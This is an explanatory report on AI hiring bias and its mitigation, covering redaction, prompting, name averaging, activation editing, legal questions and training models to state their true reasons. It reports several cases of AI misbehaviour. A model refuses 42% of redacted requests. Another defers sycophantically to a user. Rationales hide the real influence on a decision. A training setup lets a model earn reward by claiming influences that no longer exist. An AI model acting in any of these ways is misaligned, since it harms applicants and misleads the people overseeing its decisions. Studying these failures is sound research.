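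Intent is also less of an obstacle in the EU. In *Dekker* (1990), the court held that an employer's liability for sex discrimination doesn't depend on fault, so an employer couldn't avoid liability merely because nobody knew the model was reacting to names. If Wright's case arose in the EU and he established a presumption of discrimination, the employer would have to prove that race played no part in his rejection. The words "limited depth" wouldn't prove that, but rerunning his application under other names might.

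## How can the influence of unstated demographic cues be reduced?

To keep Darnell Wright's name from affecting the decision, an organisation can change the file, the prompt, the way it combines scores, or the model itself. If the name can't affect the decision, nobody has to prove in court that it did. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from hiring.

### Removing the name

Redaction software deletes names, pronouns and contact details, or replaces them with placeholders, before the model reads the file. If two versions of a CV differ only in the name, redaction makes them identical, and any remaining difference in their scores is noise.

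Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested name removal on 60 CVs in a standard Japanese format, each under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Five models scored the CVs from 1 to 10 and gave those with women's names 0.16 points more on average. A privacy filter then removed every name, which made all versions of each CV identical, so the gender difference almost vanished. But even at a temperature of zero, the models gave identical redacted files different scores about one time in six.

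The filter also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of requests in which a placeholder replaced the name, so the researchers excluded the model from this part of the study. If an employer's software treated a refusal as a rejection, the filter would replace a small bias with a much bigger problem.

Redaction is less complete in a working product. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audited a CV sorter in use on a Dutch platform for academic jobs. The sorter's redaction software removed 96.6% of surnames and 87.9% of phone numbers, and a middle initial could stop it from recognising a name. With 300 applicants, about ten surnames would remain. The missed surnames probably matter little in this tool, because swapping names changed scores by only about 0.6 points out of 100.

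A model can also redact the file. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, let two models send a rewritten prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. The models usually left out statements of race or gender but often kept "he" or "she". GPT-4.1 kept these pronouns in 18% to 33% of its calls, depending on the instruction, and a small Qwen model kept them in 65% to 78%. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer to a properly redacted prompt, both models mostly adopted it, and the significant differences between groups disappeared. This takes at least one extra run per decision. An employer could avoid the extra run by redacting the file with ordinary software and using only the blinded answer.

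### What redaction leaves behind

A CV without a name can still suggest race through details such as the applicant's college. Karvonen and Marks added this cue to anonymised CVs, using pairs of colleges from the same city to limit differences in region and academic standing. They paired Howard with Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse with Emory in Atlanta.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 nameless CVs for jobs in Singapore. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. It could identify ethnicity from languages alone but needed the other details to identify gender. Across 18 models, CVs with Chinese or Caucasian associations tended to rank above those with Malay or Indian ones. Some activities, such as a robotics club, might be relevant to a job, but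 the Chinese-associated version also won most often in a separate test where only the stated language differed, with all four models tested.

Deleting the languages would not be enough to hide an applicant's background. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave every CV the same language line and varied only the prose about community work and interests. Nine open-weight models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. They always identified it from explicit cues, but their success with subtle ones ranged from 9% to 69%. Yet any general difference in scores between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100, so a model that can recognise a background doesn't necessarily use it. The two studies used different countries, models and cues, which may explain why only one found a clear effect on outcomes.

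Removing more of the file also removes evidence about the applicant. Mohammadi and colleagues keep institution names because the names help show whether a candidate suits the post. A volunteer role may be an applicant's only experience of managing people. In triage, deleting age or sex could hide a reason to see the patient urgently.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

An instruction takes almost no effort to add to a prompt, and early results were encouraging. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0 on 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. It measured how much a person's age, race or gender changed the log-odds of a "yes", compared with a 60-year-old white man. The most effective instructions, including a reminder that discrimination is illegal, reduced the average effect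 to about 0.15. Decisions made with these instructions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones.

An effect of 0.15 is small on that scale, but it would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to almost 54%. Many recent hiring audits have found smaller gaps than that.

Karvonen and Marks included one of these instructions among their four, but racial gaps still appeared when the prompt included a company's details. The size of the gap also varied with the instruction's wording, so an employer can't assume that wording that works for one job will work for another.

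*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested two other prompts, one asking for reasons and the other appealing to the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. They did no better, and neither consistently reduced gender bias in models that are now old, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. Asking for reasons also cut the likelihood of hiring by 15% to 40%, whereas in Karvonen and Marks's experiment it made Gemini and GPT-4o more lenient.

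However, Gerszberg and colleagues use a weak measure of bias, one minus a p-value. This value depends on the number of CVs and the share accepted, as well as the strength of the preference. A prompt that makes a model reject more people could therefore appear to reduce bias without making the model fairer.

Tan and colleagues also tried asking models for a short rationale first. The average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in direct comparisons, but it narrowed for some models and the overall pattern was not significant.

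Even a direct instruction to disregard names had little effect in the Japanese experiment. It reduced women's advantage by about 0.02 points, which could be chance. The confidence interval allows for a reduction of up to 0.07 points, so the instruction may have helped a little, but far less than removing the names did.

An instruction can also shrink the gap between groups while making individual decisions worse. Christian and Mazor compared each answer with the one the same model gave when race and gender were absent. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore these traits partly reduced its group preferences, but increased the average distance from its answers without that information, from 3.85 to 4.64 in log-odds. A shift of 3.85 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%. Asking the model to imagine that it didn't know the person's race or gender raised the distance to 9.24.

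*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* reports that one instruction eliminated the racial gap in a small Gemma model's admissions decisions by making it reject every applicant, while another eliminated the gap in a small Llama model's decisions by making it accept every applicant. A claim that a prompt reduced bias therefore means little without the acceptance rates.

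Anti-bias instructions may also make a model less likely to mention race. If an instruction reduces mentions of race but not its influence on the decision, the rationale becomes less faithful.

### Averaging over swapped names

An employer could instead score every file under the same fixed set of names and average the scores. The applicant's own name then has no effect on the result, apart from noise.

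Suppose Darnell Wright's CV mentions a Howard alumni network, Daniel Wright's mentions a Georgetown one, and their experience is equal. In this invented example, the model prefers the name Daniel by 4 points and Georgetown by 5:

| Alumni network | Scored as Darnell | Scored as Daniel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | 62 | 66 | 64 |
| Georgetown | 67 | 71 | 69 |

Averaging raises Darnell's score from 62 to 64 and lowers Daniel's from 71 to 69. This removes the 4 points of the gap due to the name but leaves the 5 due to the college. Swapping the colleges as well would remove those 5 points, along with any useful information about what the applicants studied there.

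Unlike redaction, averaging gives the model ordinary-looking files with no placeholders that could trigger a refusal. But averaging over ten names takes ten runs, and the software has to change every pronoun and email address to match each name. If the model answers only yes or no, the employer can average the probability of "yes" across the runs and apply a cut-off.

Averaging also makes the decision harder to explain. With a cut-off of 65, the Howard CV passes under the name Daniel, fails under the name Darnell, and fails on its average score of 64. The model may have written one rationale for accepting the applicant and another for rejecting him, but neither was written for the average that decided the outcome.

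### Editing the model's internal signal

Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise race and gender inside the model. As in the steering experiments, their direction for race, *u*, comes from the difference between two groups' average activations, here rescaled and given a length of one. If *v* is the list of activations at some point in the model, *v*·*u* measures the strength of the race signal there. The neutral value *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average signals. The edit is:

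*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

For example, if *u* = (1, 0), *v* = (3, 2) and *b* = 1, the signal is 3. This is 2 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 2 × (1, 0) and gives *v*′ = (1, 2). If the same CV under another name had activations of (−1, 2), the edit would also turn them into (1, 2). The second number, which might carry information about experience, stays the same.

The researchers applied the midpoint edit for race and gender at every layer and every word. This reduced bias in four open-weight models from as much as 12 percentage points to typically under 1 point, and at most about 2.5. A simpler edit, which set the signal to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

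The edit also reduced the preference for historically Black colleges, even though the researchers had derived the race direction from separate, invented scenarios that didn't involve those colleges. This is their best evidence that the preference had something to do with race, not just prestige or region.

The loss of general ability was mostly small. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

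The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted, which may matter more to employers. With realistic prompts, it raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowered Mistral's from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But closing a 12-point racial gap entirely by accepting more of the disfavoured candidates would raise the overall rate by only 6 points, less than half of Gemma's 13.5-point increase. The edit probably also made Gemma more lenient towards candidates in general, and an employer using it would have to reset its cut-off.

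Editing a model requires access to its weights, so an employer that uses GPT, Claude or Gemini through an ordinary paid interface can't do it. The employer would have to either persuade the provider to make the edit or switch to an open-weight model, which might be worse at judging candidates.

An earlier attempt had weaker results. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* replaced the race signal in two small models with its average across applicants. This cut Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. It cut Llama's by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring. The method was also sensitive to layout. When admissions profiles were bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, the edit reduced Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%.

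### Testing again after each change

Small improvements are hard to confirm. In the worked example, 42 applicants out of 1,000 got in only with the cue and 18 only without it, a gap of 2.4 points. If the employer changes the system, repeats the test, and gets 33 and 24, the gap falls to 0.9 points. But the 95% margin on that 1.5-point improvement is about 2.1 points either way, so it could be chance. The remaining gap could be anywhere from −0.6 to 2.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size, the employer would need roughly 4,100 pairs in each test.

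The employer should also score the unchanged files several times, both before and after the fix. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) uses the variation between such runs as the baseline for judging demographic effects. Without that baseline, if the fix makes scores vary more between runs, the employer could mistake the added variation for a new bias or miss an old bias that it hides.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) recommends using several measures, including how often decisions flip, how far candidates move in a ranking, and the four-fifths rule. This US rule of thumb flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The original rates in the worked example, 49.8% and 52.2%, would easily pass this check because the lower rate is 95% of the higher one.

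The test should use the same response format as the product. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two CVs, one comparison gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models returned a tie in at least 94% of pairs and the disparity disappeared. They call the disparity an artefact of the test, but some of it could affect real applicants if an employer's software forces a choice.

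A fix can also damage the model's ability to recognise good candidates, and a poor accuracy test may not show it. Mohammadi and colleagues found that in their first set of 300 synthetic CVs, sorting by length alone put all 75 of the strongest candidates at the top, so a damaged model that preferred long CVs would have done very well. After they made the lengths similar, counting mentions of the publication venues named in the job advertisement separated strong from weak candidates almost as well. Trying a few crude rules like these first shows whether a model needs any judgement to do well on the accuracy test.

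Finally, the employer should test cues that it didn't try to remove, such as colleges and hobbies, and repeat the tests whenever the model, prompt or job description changes. A test that finds no effect under one prompt may find one under another, and it may miss associations that remain inside the model, as Fuentes and Mueller argue.

### A fairer decision with a false reason

Suppose redaction stops Wright's name from affecting the outcome. A rationale that omits his name is then accurate on that point. But if his CV's layout drove the decision, the stated reason, "limited depth", is still false, even though the name test shows no effect.

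An auditor who checked only how often the rationales mention demographic cues might find a rate of zero both before and after the fix, even though only the earlier rationales omitted a real influence. Making the stated reasons accurate takes separate work, such as training.

### Does neutralising race count as using it?

Redaction raises the fewest legal questions because it only withholds information from the model, whereas averaging and editing both use race or gender to cancel its effect.

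Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. An employer that added 4 points to the score of every CV with a Black-sounding name would risk breaking this rule, even if the 4 points exactly cancelled the model's bias.

Averaging is easier to defend because the software doesn't need to know anyone's race, scores every applicant under the same names, and gives no group a bonus. Activation editing is harder to classify because it changes applicants' signals by different amounts. In the small example, it lowered one signal from 3 to 1 and raised the other from −1 to 1. A rejected applicant could call that an adjustment based on race. The employer's best reply would be that the edit happens before any score exists and treats both versions of the file alike. It is unclear whether a court would regard a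 language model's judgement as a test, or an internal edit as a change to its result.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates had done much better than others. An employer is therefore legally safer if it corrects its model before anyone applies than if it reruns a finished round and changes who gets an interview.

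European data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity and religion. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Testing with invented names may largely avoid these restrictions because it doesn't require applicants' real ethnicity.

Tamkin and colleagues left companies and governments to decide whether to remove a bias that favours a historically disadvantaged group, noting that societies disagree about affirmative action. American employers have less choice, because Title VII protects members of majority and minority groups alike. Even where the law allows positive action, an employer would struggle to defend a preference that it never chose, that changes with the wording of the prompt, and that the rationales don't mention.

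## Can models be made to state the reasons that moved them?

Researchers have trained models to disclose planted cues much more often, including cues that never appeared in training. The main experiments used exam questions and short puzzles, so they don't show whether the same training would make a model disclose that Darnell Wright's name counted against him. An organisation can avoid part of the problem by using the model only to collect facts and applying a fixed rule to make the decision.

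### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Hase and Potts developed a method called Counterfactual Simulation Training. It rewards a chain of thought if another model can use it to predict how the first model would answer a changed question. It works as follows:

1. Software adds a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion or a comment marking one option as correct.
2. The model answers the question with the cue, writing out its reasoning, and also answers it without the cue.
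3. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It then predicts the answer without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state how the cue affected the answer. It has ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
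5. Training makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The cycle then repeats, for up to six rounds.

One question was whether a woman had acted unacceptably by eating a doughnut her husband was saving, and the user suggested that the answer was no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B answered no, saying the offence was minor. After training, the model first supported yes in its reasoning, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and again answered no. Hase and Potts were trying to make the model admit when it deferred to the user, not to stop it from deferring.

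Before training, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer to a question about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it detected 87%, with a false alarm rate below 3%. The study's main score combines detection and false alarms, so a model that reported an effect of the cue every time would score zero. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points out of 100 across four sets of questions on logic, ethics and law. Prompting raised scores much less. On general knowledge questions, describing the test to Qwen3-235B raised its score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

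The improvement also carried over to some new material. Qwen3-235B's score on cues held out of training rose from 35 to 70. A smaller model trained only on general knowledge questions went from 25 to 72 on medical exam questions. But training on cues that counted against an option, for example by marking it as incorrect, raised the score on such cues only from 53 to 57. A name that counts against an applicant may be closer to that kind of cue, though the comparison is loose.

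The method helped far less when the changes weren't planted cues. When a model wrote related questions instead, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four sets the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Another experiment, in which Hase and Potts put the cue only in the changed question, suggests why. The model had to say in advance how it would react to a cue without knowing which one would appear, and discussing the wrong cue didn't help the simulator. A CV presents a similar difficulty, since the name, college, layout or tone might each have affected the decision.

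### Rewarding a mention only when the factor mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained post-hoc explanations instead. They inserted a random word into a question, or added someone's opinion about the answer, and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They then showed the model the edited question with its own answer and had it write 16 explanations. Each explanation earned a reward of 1 or 0:

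| | Explanation mentions the addition | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The addition changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| The addition didn't change the answer | 0 | 1 |

Training makes the explanations that beat the average of their group more likely. This only works if both rows contain plenty of cases. If a name changes 2 decisions in 100, a model that never mentions names earns an average reward of 0.98. The researchers therefore balanced their data so that the addition had changed the answer in half the cases. With 100 such cases, different habits would score like this:

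| What the model does | Right when influenced | Right when not influenced | Average reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions every addition | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mentions none | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Is usually accurate | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The last column is the correlation between influence and mention, which is the study's main measure of faithfulness.

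A model that stopped being influenced, and so mentioned nothing, should receive the full reward, because all 100 cases would belong in the bottom right cell of the first table. But Cheah and colleagues determined influence only once, from the untrained model, so their labels would still mark 50 cases as influenced and the model would receive only 0.50. It could double its reward by claiming influences that no longer existed. The researchers acknowledge that the labels can become outdated and say that some of their gains may come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels. Updating the labels would fix the reward, but the correlation would then be impossible to calculate, because neither influence nor mention would vary.

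They trained two small models on questions about social situations and about whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models on more questions of the same kinds and on two new datasets, which covered common sense and multi-step factual questions:

| Model and type of addition | Familiar datasets: before | Familiar datasets: after | New datasets: before | New datasets: after |
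|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B, opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Only the gains for opinions clearly carried over to new datasets. Training on one type of addition did little to improve scores on the other. In the results table, Llama's score on random words rose from 0.05 to 0.18 after training on opinions, but the paper's text describes the transfer as going from random words to opinions. Qwen showed no such gain.

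The researchers also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. The models improved at this but still tended to leave the addition out of their explanations. A model that can identify an influence when asked may therefore need separate training to mention it unprompted.

### The case for self-consistency

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a general case for training on related responses together. Developers usually judge each response separately. On its own, the rejection of Darnell Wright for "limited depth" looks reasonable, and the fault appears only when it is compared with the acceptance of Daniel. The paper proposes scoring a set of responses 0 if it satisfies a chosen relation and −1 if it doesn't. The relation might require the same decision on both files, or an explanation from the model that accounts for the difference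 between them.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to know the right decision about Wright to see that the two decisions conflict. Pres and colleagues argue that spotting an inconsistency is much easier than writing a consistent response, so models can do most of the checking. They also think that if models could reliably explain their own decisions, that would justify some loss of accuracy where decisions are too important to leave opaque.

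A model can be consistent in bad ways, though, such as treating Darnell and Daniel alike by rejecting everyone. Pres and colleagues would guard against this by also rewarding useful answers. They also warn that people who judge explanations can fall for persuasive but false ones, and that training would then reinforce persuasiveness. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) adds the objection that this training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which cues to follow. This would matter in triage, where a model should ignore a patient's name but respond to a newborn's age.

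### Would it work on real applications?

Automatic scorers often disagree about whether a model has mentioned a planted cue, and training on their scores can build their mistakes into the model. In one example from Cheah and colleagues, adding "smilingly" to a sentence about a photo shoot changed Qwen's answer. The untrained model explained that the sentence "introduces the idea of smiling", which identifies the right factor, but the scorer was matching words and gave it 0. A trained version gave nearly the same explanation but used the word "smilingly", and the scorer gave it 1.

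The second example is worse because the explanation contradicts the answer. The question was what Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions, would want to do next, and the researchers had inserted the word "tutorially" into one option. A trained model chose the option about making sure the directions were accurate. It then explained that Remy wouldn't worry about accuracy, or about organising the directions in a "tutorially" fashion. The explanation earned the full reward because it contained the inserted word. A scorer like this would also reward a model for saying that Wright's name was not a factor when it was.

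Random variation would also make some labels wrong. In the earlier worked example, 60 of 1,000 decisions changed with the cue, but the cue may have caused only 24 of those changes. If so, a developer who labelled all 60 as influenced would teach the model to attribute 36 random changes to the cue.

Broader training data may help with transfer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) say in *Would this change your answer?* that no earlier training of this kind had been shown to generalise to an entirely different setting. They used an automated investigator to find odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

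The researchers then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models got better at predicting this for prompts from a new source and for planted hints. Applicants need models to explain the causes in their own words, but training for this had weak and mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the system can check whether an edit changes the model's behaviour by making the edit and running the model again.

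In the training experiment closest to screening, models learned to choose on behalf of invented people with random preferences. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that the gains from training in self-description extended to kinds of choice the training examples hadn't covered. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that accurate reports can emerge from training on decisions alone, though only for simple preferences in one family of models.

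### An honest admission

Suppose the training worked and the model's rationale for rejecting Wright included the fact that his name had counted against him. He would have better evidence for a lawsuit, and the employer could hardly claim that it honestly believed in "limited depth". But he would still have been rejected, and disclosing this wouldn't make the decision lawful. Activation editing and redaction are meant to remove the influence, whereas this training only gets the model to report it.

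An employer could hold back any decision that comes with such a disclosure and score the file again without the name, but it should expect many false alarms. Suppose names change 24 decisions in 1,000, and the model discloses this as reliably as the trained GPT-OSS-120B disclosed cues in the sentence puzzles. It would flag about 21 of the 24, but with a false alarm rate of 3%, it would also wrongly flag about 29 of the other 976, so more than half of its flags would be false. That is tolerable if a flag only triggers another check, but a flag would be a poor basis for telling an applicant that he was rejected because of his race.

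### Letting a rule decide

The alternative is to take the decision away from the model. The model extracts facts from the file, a published rule turns them into a decision, and ordinary software works out the reason from the rule. Here is an invented rule for an engineering job, applied to the same CV under two names:

| | Points available | Daniel | Darnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | 1 per year, up to 8 | 6 | 5 |
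| Engineering licence | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Communication | Model's rating, 1 to 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 12 needed for an interview | 13 | 11 |

The software can show Darnell that he was one point short and where he lost points. This explains exactly how the rule reached its result. But his name could still have affected the numbers the rule used. For example, the model may have counted a year of freelance work as relevant for Daniel but not for Darnell.

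Darnell can find that mistake by comparing the form with his CV, and correcting it would raise his score to 12 points and get him an interview. The communication rating is harder to contest because nothing in the file settles whether he deserves a 3 or a 4. If he asks why he got a 3, the model has to explain its own judgement, and that explanation could be as unfaithful as "limited depth". The employer would do better to drop the rating or replace it with facts that someone can check.

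A rule also makes auditing easier. The auditor can swap the names and compare each extracted fact directly, without waiting for a decision to change. A fixed rule is less flexible, though, because it gives no credit for an unusual strength that nobody thought to list. The rule may also disadvantage a group, for instance by deducting points for career gaps, but the computed reason would show this.

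### Right reason, wrong advice

Even when a rule determines the decision, a model's explanation can mislead the applicant. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 models on refusals under seven sets of rules, including US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualified them. The model's explanation cited only the assets, so a family that reduced them and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

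That explanation is true and cites the correct regulation. It fails because a refusal with several independent grounds stands until the applicant has dealt with all of them. The study therefore measured how often changing the facts an explanation cited could reverse the decision:

| Independent reasons for refusal | 11 small open-weight models | Same models, asked to name every rule | Five leading commercial models |
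|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences for an internal log, which probably encouraged the smaller models to stop after one reason. Asking them what the applicant should change was no substitute for asking for every rule. When three of the smaller models gave such advice, following it to the letter reversed only 17% to 21% of refusals.

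Three models acting as judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but these ratings barely separated the useful explanations from the useless ones. When Arunkumar V asked the judges whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge separated them almost perfectly.

Some applicants can't do anything to qualify. Under the public housing rules, facts the applicant couldn't change were enough to disqualify them in 86% of the possible combinations of facts that gave two or more reasons for refusal. This is a share of possible cases, not of real families. An explanation for a family in this position should say that no change would help. The official commentary on US lending rules advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, but a notice that follows this advice could leave out a fifth reason that is enough for a refusal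 on its own.

The study concludes that organisations should build these explanations from the decision rule itself. Software can list every reason, find the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision, or establish that no such set exists. A model could still write the letter. When three of the smaller models received the full list of reasons, 95% of their explanations cited enough of them to reverse the refusal. A fixed template could avoid the omissions in the rest.
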